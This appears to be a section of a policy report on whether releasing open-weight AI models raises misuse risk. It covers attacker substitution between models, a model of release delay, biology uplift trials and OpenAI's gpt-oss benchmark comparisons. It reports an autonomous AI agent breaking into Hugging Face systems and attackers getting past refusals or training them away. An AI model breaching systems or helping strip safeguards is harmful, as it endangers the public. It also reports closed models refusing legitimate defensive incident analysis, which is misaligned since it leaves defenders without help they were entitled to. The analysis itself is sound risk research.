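Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without raising the risk of misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions "questionable" and the third "unlikely", and say the list may be incomplete. They were writing about safeguards in general, but a developer that publishes weights gives up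 most of its safeguards at once, so the conditions apply at least as strongly to open release.

### Finding the other model and switching to it

Someone planning an attack may not know which model would help most. Williams and colleagues suggest that such a person might settle for a famous but less capable model. If the developer of the famous model then weakens its safeguards, the attacker gains, even though an equally dangerous model was already available.

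Attackers are more likely to know which models are dangerous in cybersecurity, because government testers name them publicly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies an open model, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, that matches one of Anthropic's restricted models at attacking simulated networks. The news site The Record reported the result the next day, including AISI's remark that the model had refused none of its tasks. Evaluators of biological risk often publish less, which Zhang notes may keep hazardous information from spreading. Attackers may then know less about which models are dangerous in biology, which weakens the argument that they would use another model instead. A developer that makes this argument by naming an equally dangerous model also informs attackers about that model.

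Switching from a closed model to an open one can remove an obstacle. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a test by a biosecurity organisation, the most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous biology questions, while the best-scoring open model refused less than half. Open models can also be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. (DeepSeek's model also got less far than the others.)

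Hardware can be a bigger barrier. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running its Kimi K3 model, whereas the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. An attacker could pay a hosting company to run the larger model, but that company might notice what the attacker was doing. A new model that is no more capable than Kimi K3 could therefore still add risk if it ran on a good laptop, and a reviewer who compared only the two models' capability scores would miss that risk.

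The best-documented case of substitution involves defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the hosting platform Hugging Face's systems. According to Commey, the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. Experts blocked by one model's safeguards can evidently switch quickly to another. But Hugging Face works with open models every day, so the case is weak evidence of how a novice would cope.

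### Using two models together

Two models may have different strengths, so a person may do better with both than with either one. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this problem by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. One of SecureBio's priorities for 2026 is addressing the malicious use of several models in combination.

Reviewers should compare a group that has only the existing open model with a group that has both the existing model and the new one, because attackers will have access to both after the release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5.0% chance of success with either model alone and a 5.8% chance with both. A trial that gives one group the existing model and the other group only the new one will show no increase, even though the release adds 0.8 percentage points.

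Combining a new model with an existing one is most likely to help attackers when the two are good at different things. A developer therefore can't show that its model is harmless by arguing only that its strengths differ from the existing model's. The benefit of combining models may still be small in practice, especially if the new model is better at everything.

### The share of attackers who would have to switch

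The running invented example can show how much substitution a release needs. An attacker succeeds 2.0% of the time with ordinary resources, 5.0% with the best existing open model and 5.5% with the new one. Suppose that the developer would otherwise withhold the new model completely. Let *s* be the share of attackers who would then use the existing open model, while the rest make do with ordinary resources. The baseline is

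2.0(1 − *s*) + 5.0*s* = 2.0 + 3.0*s* percent.

If every attacker adopts the new model once it is public, the release adds

5.5 − (2.0 + 3.0*s*) = 3.5 − 3.0*s* percentage points.

With an acceptance margin of 1 point, the release passes only if *s* is at least 2.5/3.0, or about 83%. If half the attackers would switch, the increase is 2.0 points, twice the margin. The standard moving baseline sets *s* to 100% without saying so, which is how it arrives at an increase of only 0.5 points. (The earlier comparison with controlled access needed 80%, because attackers who did not switch could still use the new model as a guarded service.)

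The calculation assumes that all attackers are equally skilled and do equal damage when they succeed, that the release does not change the number of attempts, and that nobody gains from combining models. It also assumes that everyone adopts the new model, which makes the release look riskier. This is the most doubtful assumption, because a person who has never heard of the existing model may never hear of the new one either.

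Let *a* be the share who would use the new model, and suppose these people include everyone who would have used the old one. The increase is then 3.5*a* − 3.0*s* points. If exactly the same people would use either model, *a* equals *s* and the increase is 0.5*s*, so the release passes however few people switch. If 60% would use the new model but 30% would have used the old one, the increase is 1.2 points and the release fails.

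A low rate of substitution is not enough reason to block a release. The reviewer also needs to know how many attackers would use the new model but would not have used the old one. This may depend on the new model's fame, price and ease of use as much as on its ability. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including the number of attackers whom only an easy public release would enable.

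### Novices, skilled groups and states

Novices are the least likely to switch to another model. They may not know which model to look for, may lack the hardware for a large one, and may give up after a refusal that an expert would get around. If only 30% of them would use the existing model and all would use the new one, the release adds 2.6 points for this group. Researchers have run trials to test the separate question of whether models help novices much with practical biology.

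A skilled group would probably know about the existing model and be able to run it. If 95% of such groups would switch to it, the increase is 0.65 points and the release passes. Money is unlikely to stop them, at least in cybersecurity. Zhang describes one of the lower tiers in a RAND classification of attackers as a single proficient person with a few weeks and a budget of up to $10,000. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026, in The Record) gives AISI's figure of about $42 for each successful simulated attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so $10,000 would pay for more than 200 of them. But skilled groups are also the best placed to combine models, so a high rate of switching does not by itself show that the release would add little risk from them.

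Some states could train a comparable model themselves or steal one. Commey argues that withholding a new model doesn't deny the ability to a state that already has an adequate substitute, though it may still prevent misuse by others and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. But a state with little AI expertise may have no better alternatives than a well-funded private group, and a developer usually cannot find out what a foreign government has.

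A single value of *s* can therefore mislead. If novices make nine in ten attempts but skilled groups would cause nearly all the deaths, the average depends mostly on the novices. Reviewers would do better to estimate substitution, success and damage separately for each group.

Few developers have published enough for anyone to check such an estimate. Zhang compared how twelve developers' safety policies describe attackers. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" for biological and similar threats, while Meta's covers everyone from small, low-skilled cells to groups with extensive resources. Magic, a coding company, was unusually specific about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Some policies do not describe an attacker at all. Zhang adds that major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and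 MiniMax, have largely published nothing of this kind.

### How many months a release brings forward

Even if no existing open model is as good as the new one, another developer may soon publish one that is. In that case, the release makes the ability available earlier, and the reviewer should count only the harm done in the months between the two releases.

Suppose attackers with ordinary resources make 40 attempts a year, and releasing the new model raises each attempt's chance of success from 2.0% to 5.5%, adding 1.4 successes a year. If another developer would have published an equally useful model six months later, the release accounts for only 0.7 of those successes. The release may matter more if defenders would have used those six months to prepare, or if it helps other developers catch up sooner.

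Several organisations have estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It based the newer estimate on two kinds of cybersecurity test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not try to draw out their full ability.

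Its December update, which tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, found that the gap had "broadly held". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a somewhat longer gap, using an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

These figures are about cybersecurity, and AISI warns against applying its July results to other abilities. Estimates of the lag in general ability are similar or shorter. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months; its earlier estimate was three. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open model on 3 December had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. None of these figures measures the lag in biology.

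How far a model lags in general is an unreliable guide to how far it lags at a particular task. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest closed models at cyberattacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. A model that is behind in general might even be ahead at the task that worries reviewers.

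A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much ability changes in that time. Epoch AI compares its four-month gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When progress is fast, a release that brings an ability forward by just four months may still give attackers a large advantage during that time.

The lag between closed and open models is most relevant to a company considering publishing one of the best closed models. If the new model is better than existing open models but worse than the best closed ones, the reviewer needs to know how soon another open model would match it. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. This roughly indicates the gap between open developers, although other Chinese models may fall between the two.

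### Commey's model of delay

Withholding a model delays some people more than others, and it delays defenders as well as attackers. Commey modelled these delays mathematically for a developer that has already trained a dual-use AI model. The analysis covers sophisticated attackers, who look for a substitute if they cannot get the AI model; opportunistic attackers, who mostly act only when access is easy; and defenders spread over many organisations.

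The model assumes that the chance of finding an adequate substitute stays constant over time for anyone still looking. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a member still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). If the new model is worth *q* to the group, releasing it immediately therefore adds

*q* × *e*^(−λ*t*)

to what the group could otherwise be expected to have by then. The table applies this to Commey's illustrative rates after one year.

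| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Share of the model's value that release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunists who would find no substitute | No substitute | 100% |

If the model is equally useful to everyone, release here helps opportunists most, then defenders, then sophisticated attackers, because more of the sophisticated attackers would have found a substitute anyway. If defenders instead find substitutes much faster than attackers, at rates of 1.5 and 0.2, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders. Even when attackers find substitutes quickly, release can add more to them than to defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

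Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, and immediate open release with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions. The comparison adds up each policy's benefits and harms over time, including a one-off penalty for publishing weights, because nobody can recall them. With the illustrative values, early access for defenders did best, slightly ahead of open release with safeguards. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some opportunists.

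Early access is useful only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ and have exclusive access for τ years, the chance that they manage it is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is now the sophisticated attackers' rate. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ. A year of early access then gives the defenders about a 70% chance. Two weeks, the delay that Z.AI chose for GLM-5.3, gives them about 9%.

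Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and none was best in all of them. Open release with safeguards came first in 43.6% of combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range of values tested, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came first 7.7% of the time with a narrower range and 32.3% with a wider one.

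Over the ranges tested, the harm from opportunists affected the results more than how quickly sophisticated attackers could switch models, although supporters of the moving baseline usually concentrate on switching. Controlled access came out ahead in only 2.5% of the combinations of assumptions with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those with the most. It came out ahead in 12.9% of the combinations in which sophisticated attackers found substitutes fastest, and in 25.3% of those in which they were slowest.

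Commey assumes that groups find substitutes independently, as they might through theft or private purchase. This assumption fits the debate over open weights poorly, because when a rival publishes an equally capable model, attackers, defenders and opportunists all get access on the same day. Commey counts rival releases among the routes to a substitute but acknowledges that the paper's model cannot represent such shared events. If they are common, opportunists would not wait indefinitely, and the 100% in the table is too high.

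The examples also come mainly from cybersecurity. Commey finds that open release with safeguards does better when wide access makes defenders more productive. This productivity gain is probably smaller or slower in biology, where defence depends less on AI.

### Releases that have not happened yet

A developer may want to include a rival's model in its baseline before that model exists, because it expects somebody to publish one soon. Anthropic's former policy allowed this when a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds. OpenAI has to confirm that the other model already exists, which is the better rule for open weights.

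Testers can't evaluate a future model, and its developer might remove dangerous biological material from the training data, delay releasing the weights or keep them private. Even a correct forecast of a model's general ability would not establish how useful the model would be to attackers, as Kimi K3 shows.

Forecasts of general ability can also fail. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended a trend line in June and projected that open models would catch up with closed ones around 3 December. Dborin did not take the date seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka, using a related index, found that open models were still three months behind.

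An open model's lag can be measured only after it catches up. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 took 4.3 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview on one measure, but nobody could have known that number when o1-preview came out. An average of past lags also includes only the abilities that open models have already matched, so it can make catching up look quicker and more certain than it is.

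A small chance of error can matter a great deal. In the earlier calculation, a release added 1.4 successful attacks a year, or 0.7 in total if a rival published an equal model after six months. Suppose the developer is 80% sure that this will happen, but there is a 20% chance that no such model appears for three years. The expected number of extra successes is then

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 1.4,

which is twice the number the developer would get by treating the forecast as certain.

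Ignoring forecasts altogether would be the opposite mistake, because reviewers would then attribute to the release years of harm that a rival's model would probably have made possible anyway. Reviewers can account for an expected release by weighting each possible date by its probability, as in this calculation. But a developer that expects a rival's model within six months can also wait for it. If the rival publishes, the developer can test that model and then release its own, having lost a few months of use. If the rival doesn't publish, the developer can still decide to withhold its weights, which it couldn't do after releasing them.

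## What AI models add to ordinary resources

Whether attackers would switch models matters only if the models help them. If AI adds almost nothing to what a person can do with a search engine and a textbook, the fixed and moving baselines are nearly equal and usually lead to the same conclusion. If AI already adds a lot, measuring risk against the moving baseline leaves out danger that would be included under the fixed one. In the invented example, existing open models had raised an attacker's chance of success from 2.0% to 5.0%. Uplift trials with an internet-only control group can show whether AI has had a similar effect in biology.

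In these trials, AI helped novices a great deal with test questions. The evidence on written plans is mixed, and the largest laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome.

### Early demonstrations and the first comparisons

In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use biological information. As Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the exercise had no control group, so nobody could tell how far the same people would have got with a search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

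Two studies in early 2024 tested what AI models add to internet search. In one, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students looked for the information needed at each stage of an invented scenario. (An LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind chatbots.) Half had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

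RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well, and experts judged how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues report that the difference in viability between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. RAND went further and announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the announcement might overstate the results because the teams had only written plans.

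Both experiments used models from 2023, and later models have done much better in some of the same kinds of test.

### Test questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gains from AI. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between internet search and AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, usually one each. The AI group could use several mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

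AI raised the novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the odds of a right answer. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. These results depend heavily on the ten people who answered the written questions, although chance is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

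AI did not improve novices' scores on a long virology design exercise: they averaged 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. They also suspect that the exercise tested reading a paper more than finding one, because everyone had received the key paper. If so, uplift depends a good deal on what the control group starts with, and someone who already has the right paper may gain much less from AI than someone who has to find it.

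### Written plans

Developers have mostly tested uplift by asking people to plan an attack. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's 2025 trials with novices showed notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. In Anthropic's 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, with 33 PhD-level biologists, participants with AI scored significantly higher than those with the internet alone, averaging 0.64 out of 1 against 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully viable.

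The largest published trial of this kind, by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants across all four CBRN areas, most with a little relevant education. In biology, 49 people planned with a pre-release model from the start, and 45 used only a search engine. Another 45 wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

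The trial found no material uplift in biology, even though the experts rated 19% of the model-assisted biological work as expert-level instruction. The definition of "material" was strict: an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. For an estimated chance of success, 10% of the scale is ten percentage points, which is ten times the acceptance margin in the invented example. A real increase of five points would therefore not have counted as material.

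The same trial did find material uplift for radiological weapons. A developer that tested only biology would have missed it.

### Laboratory work

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The paper credits the internet-only group with three successes after two attempts but describes only two. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as a pilot, and it is useful mainly for their observations of how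 people used AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no scientific instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which involved growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

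| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. That count overstates the evidence for an advantage, because someone who gets further in a task counts at every step along the way. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the success rate with AI on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

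### Why no significant difference does not mean no difference

The researchers designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people completed them that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The main result, a ratio of 0.79, also has a very wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's 6.6% success rate is taken as exact, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of 1.6% to 17.2%, so AI could have lowered the rate by as much as five percentage points or raised it by almost eleven.

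The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect, such as the 40.4% that the researchers had planned for, but it is nearly useless for checking an acceptance margin of one percentage point. A trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 7.6% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. A reviewer who cares about increases that small will need evidence other than laboratory trials of complete success.

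The result surprised people. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict it. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

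Parry and colleagues also asked about a larger effect. If a repeat of the trial found that 5% of novices succeeded with the internet and 25% with AI, the respondents' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. They evidently thought a fivefold uplift would raise the risk by much less than five times, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

### Why questions, plans and laboratory work give different results

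A test question gives the novice a problem that an expert has already put into words. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. Even on test questions, people did not get everything they could from the models. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3% and experts without AI scored 32.5%.

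In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The AI group's confidence in AI fell between the second and eighth weeks, while more of the people without AI came to believe it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text does not.

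A trial that measures only whether people complete a whole procedure can also overlook gains on individual tasks. If AI makes people 1.25 times as likely to complete one of three tasks and has no effect on the other two, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.6% to about 8.2%, assuming the tasks are independent. Such a trial would almost certainly miss that increase.

Nobody carries out the plans, so the graders in the Amazon trial had to predict whether each step would work, and experts can misjudge what a beginner would manage in practice.

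Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of hands-on skill is only part of what holds back novices who use AI. They examined the AI conversations and notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues, concentrating on a step in which participants chose materials and a method for the DNA task. A model could in principle have got this step right without any lab work.

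The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both suitable materials and a suitable method, which makes the success rate at the hands-on stage as high as 41%. People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% could be too high for the rest. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written requests better.

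This matters for anyone who treats inexperience as a lasting protection, because hands-on skill improves slowly but a new model can correct bad advice overnight. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying too much on inexperience, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this warning some support, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher.

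Experts in neighbouring fields may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that such experts may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. One example, familiar from the horsepox debate, is a capable molecular biologist who has never worked with a particular virus. This person could recognise bad advice and already knows how to work in a laboratory, so a result for undergraduates may be a poor guide to how much AI would help them.

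### Whether the control group really had no AI

A fixed baseline needs a control group without AI, which is increasingly hard to find. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and found that researchers often designed and documented them poorly.

Hong and colleagues took more care than most, using firewalls on the devices and the network to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Afterwards, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had participants use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the AI summary. They could not rule out that people used AI elsewhere, but most people answering the written questions were hourly staff with little reason to cheat. Gupta and colleagues describe their control group's tool as a "traditional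 search engine", so it is unclear whether AI summaries were switched off.

Hidden AI use in the control group normally makes uplift look smaller than it is. If a share *c* of the group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured effect will on average be 1 − *c* times the true effect. If 4 of 76 control participants use AI this way, a true increase of 10 percentage points would appear as about 9.5. Undetected use would have to be far more common than that to explain the null result in the laboratory. But in an ordinary office study with no firewall, half the control group might read AI summaries without thinking of it as using AI.

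Blocking AI during a trial does not undo participants' earlier experience of it. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training in using language models before dividing them into two groups, so that both groups would have similar skill with AI. The internet group also could not post on forums, send emails or ask a friend, as a person with "ordinary resources" normally could.

The right control group depends on the purpose of the trial. Blocking AI summaries gives a fair approximation of a fixed baseline. A trial of what a new model adds for someone searching the web in December 2026 should leave the summaries on, though its result will then be measured partly against a moving baseline. Two trials can therefore both describe their control groups as "internet only" and reach different results without either having made a mistake.

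### What the trials can say about open weights

All these trials tested hosted models or a developer's unreleased model, so none directly measured an open release. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest in one respect, because the companies had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This made its participants more like users of a downloaded model than ordinary customers. But unlike an attacker with the weights, they could not retrain a model on biological data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that software which lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable, and can produce help that the model would refuse to give by itself.

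Safeguards on hosted models may have made little difference on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their AI group gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. If attackers found it as easy, releasing the weights would remove little protection. But answering a test question is very different from asking for help with a weapon, and the 89.6% figure doesn't measure how often participants succeeded in getting past the safeguards.

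The Amazon trial shows that a favourable result may not apply to an open model. After finding uplift for radiological weapons, the developers trained the model to resist such requests and updated its content moderation system. The model then passed a second test. But if its weights were released, users could run it without the moderation system and could try to undo the training.

The age of the evidence is an even bigger problem. The main laboratory result describes models from the middle of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through the trial. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk. Together with the corrected mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, this makes it likely that a model from late 2026 would help novices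 more, though how much more is uncertain. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial.

Open models have improved too. If their lag in biology is similar to the four to seven months that AISI estimated for cybersecurity, the best open models surpassed those mid-2025 systems some time ago. In that case, the 2025 trial may be a reasonable guide to what older open models add to internet access, but it probably understates what a new one would add.

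Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, writes in a METR post (2026) that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. He proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers do before each release. If a trial finds a larger effect than expected, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards. Righetti says the proposal does not work for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

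## How new models are measured against existing ones

Trials with human participants take months, so developers about to publish a model's weights usually compare its scores with those of existing models on the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab did it for Inkling in July 2026. Both concluded that the release would add little to what people could already download. The strength of that conclusion depends on which existing models they tested, how thoroughly they tested them, and what they counted as a small difference.

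### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, along with a study of the larger model's worst-case dangers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they gave the change in dangerous abilities "relative to existing technologies" more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

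*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes two questions OpenAI asked about releasing gpt-oss. The first was whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the company's "High" danger threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second question, which involved comparing gpt-oss with rival models, was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models as a group.

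The reference set had three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much web access would help an open rival. To represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model, OpenAI used a version of its own hosted model o3 that does not refuse requests. Some benchmarks also had scores from human experts.

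To estimate the worst case, OpenAI further trained an internal copy of gpt-oss as a well-funded attacker might. Wallace and colleagues compared this copy with rival open-weight models on four biology benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Further-trained gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | About equal to Kimi K2 |
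| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures that experts have used | Significantly ahead |

The further-trained copy scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written answers because it refused to give any, so a review of that version alone would have made the model look harmless on this benchmark.

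SecureBio ran four more tests. They covered common methods in molecular biology (200 questions), solving problems in virology (101), expertise that very few biologists have (70), and knowledge needed to work with selected pathogens. On average, the further-trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Agarwal and colleagues describe SecureBio's findings a little differently, saying that gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". SecureBio also set longer exercises and probed the model by hand, which may explain the difference.

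Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

TroubleshootingBench comes closest to testing the hands-on know-how that many people count on as a barrier to misuse, and even the ordinary version of gpt-oss beat the rival open models on it. OpenAI's statement that some open rival scored at or near gpt-oss "on most evaluations" allows for this exception. However, gpt-oss led a weak group, since every model scored below 36.4%, the threshold for the top fifth of 12 experts.

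Greenblatt, in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, accepts that the tests "pretty strongly" indicate that gpt-oss is not much better than other open models at helping with biology, but he guesses that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation, and more if other developers were as careful as OpenAI. He puts the chance that gpt-oss really met the High threshold at perhaps 25%. He still tentatively supports the release for its value to safety research. In his view, the overall risk from models this capable matters more than the comparison if the aim is to avoid a race to the bottom. Wallace and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that a series of open releases could push abilities to a high or critical level without any one of them making a clear jump.

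### Unequal testing effort

OpenAI gave further training to gpt-oss but not to the open rivals it was tested against. On the written answers, only gpt-oss could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to train every rival the same way.

Suppose a new model scores 60% as published and 68% after further training, while its closest rival scores 58% as published and would score 66% after the same training. Comparing the trained new model with the untrained rival gives a lead of 10 points, but treating the two models alike gives a lead of only 2, so the unequal comparison exaggerates what the release adds. Wallace and colleagues point out that a developer that finds only a small lead despite this exaggeration has a stronger case for release. They also made a fairer comparison, using the ordinary gpt-oss without web access, and found that a rival usually scored at or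 near its level.

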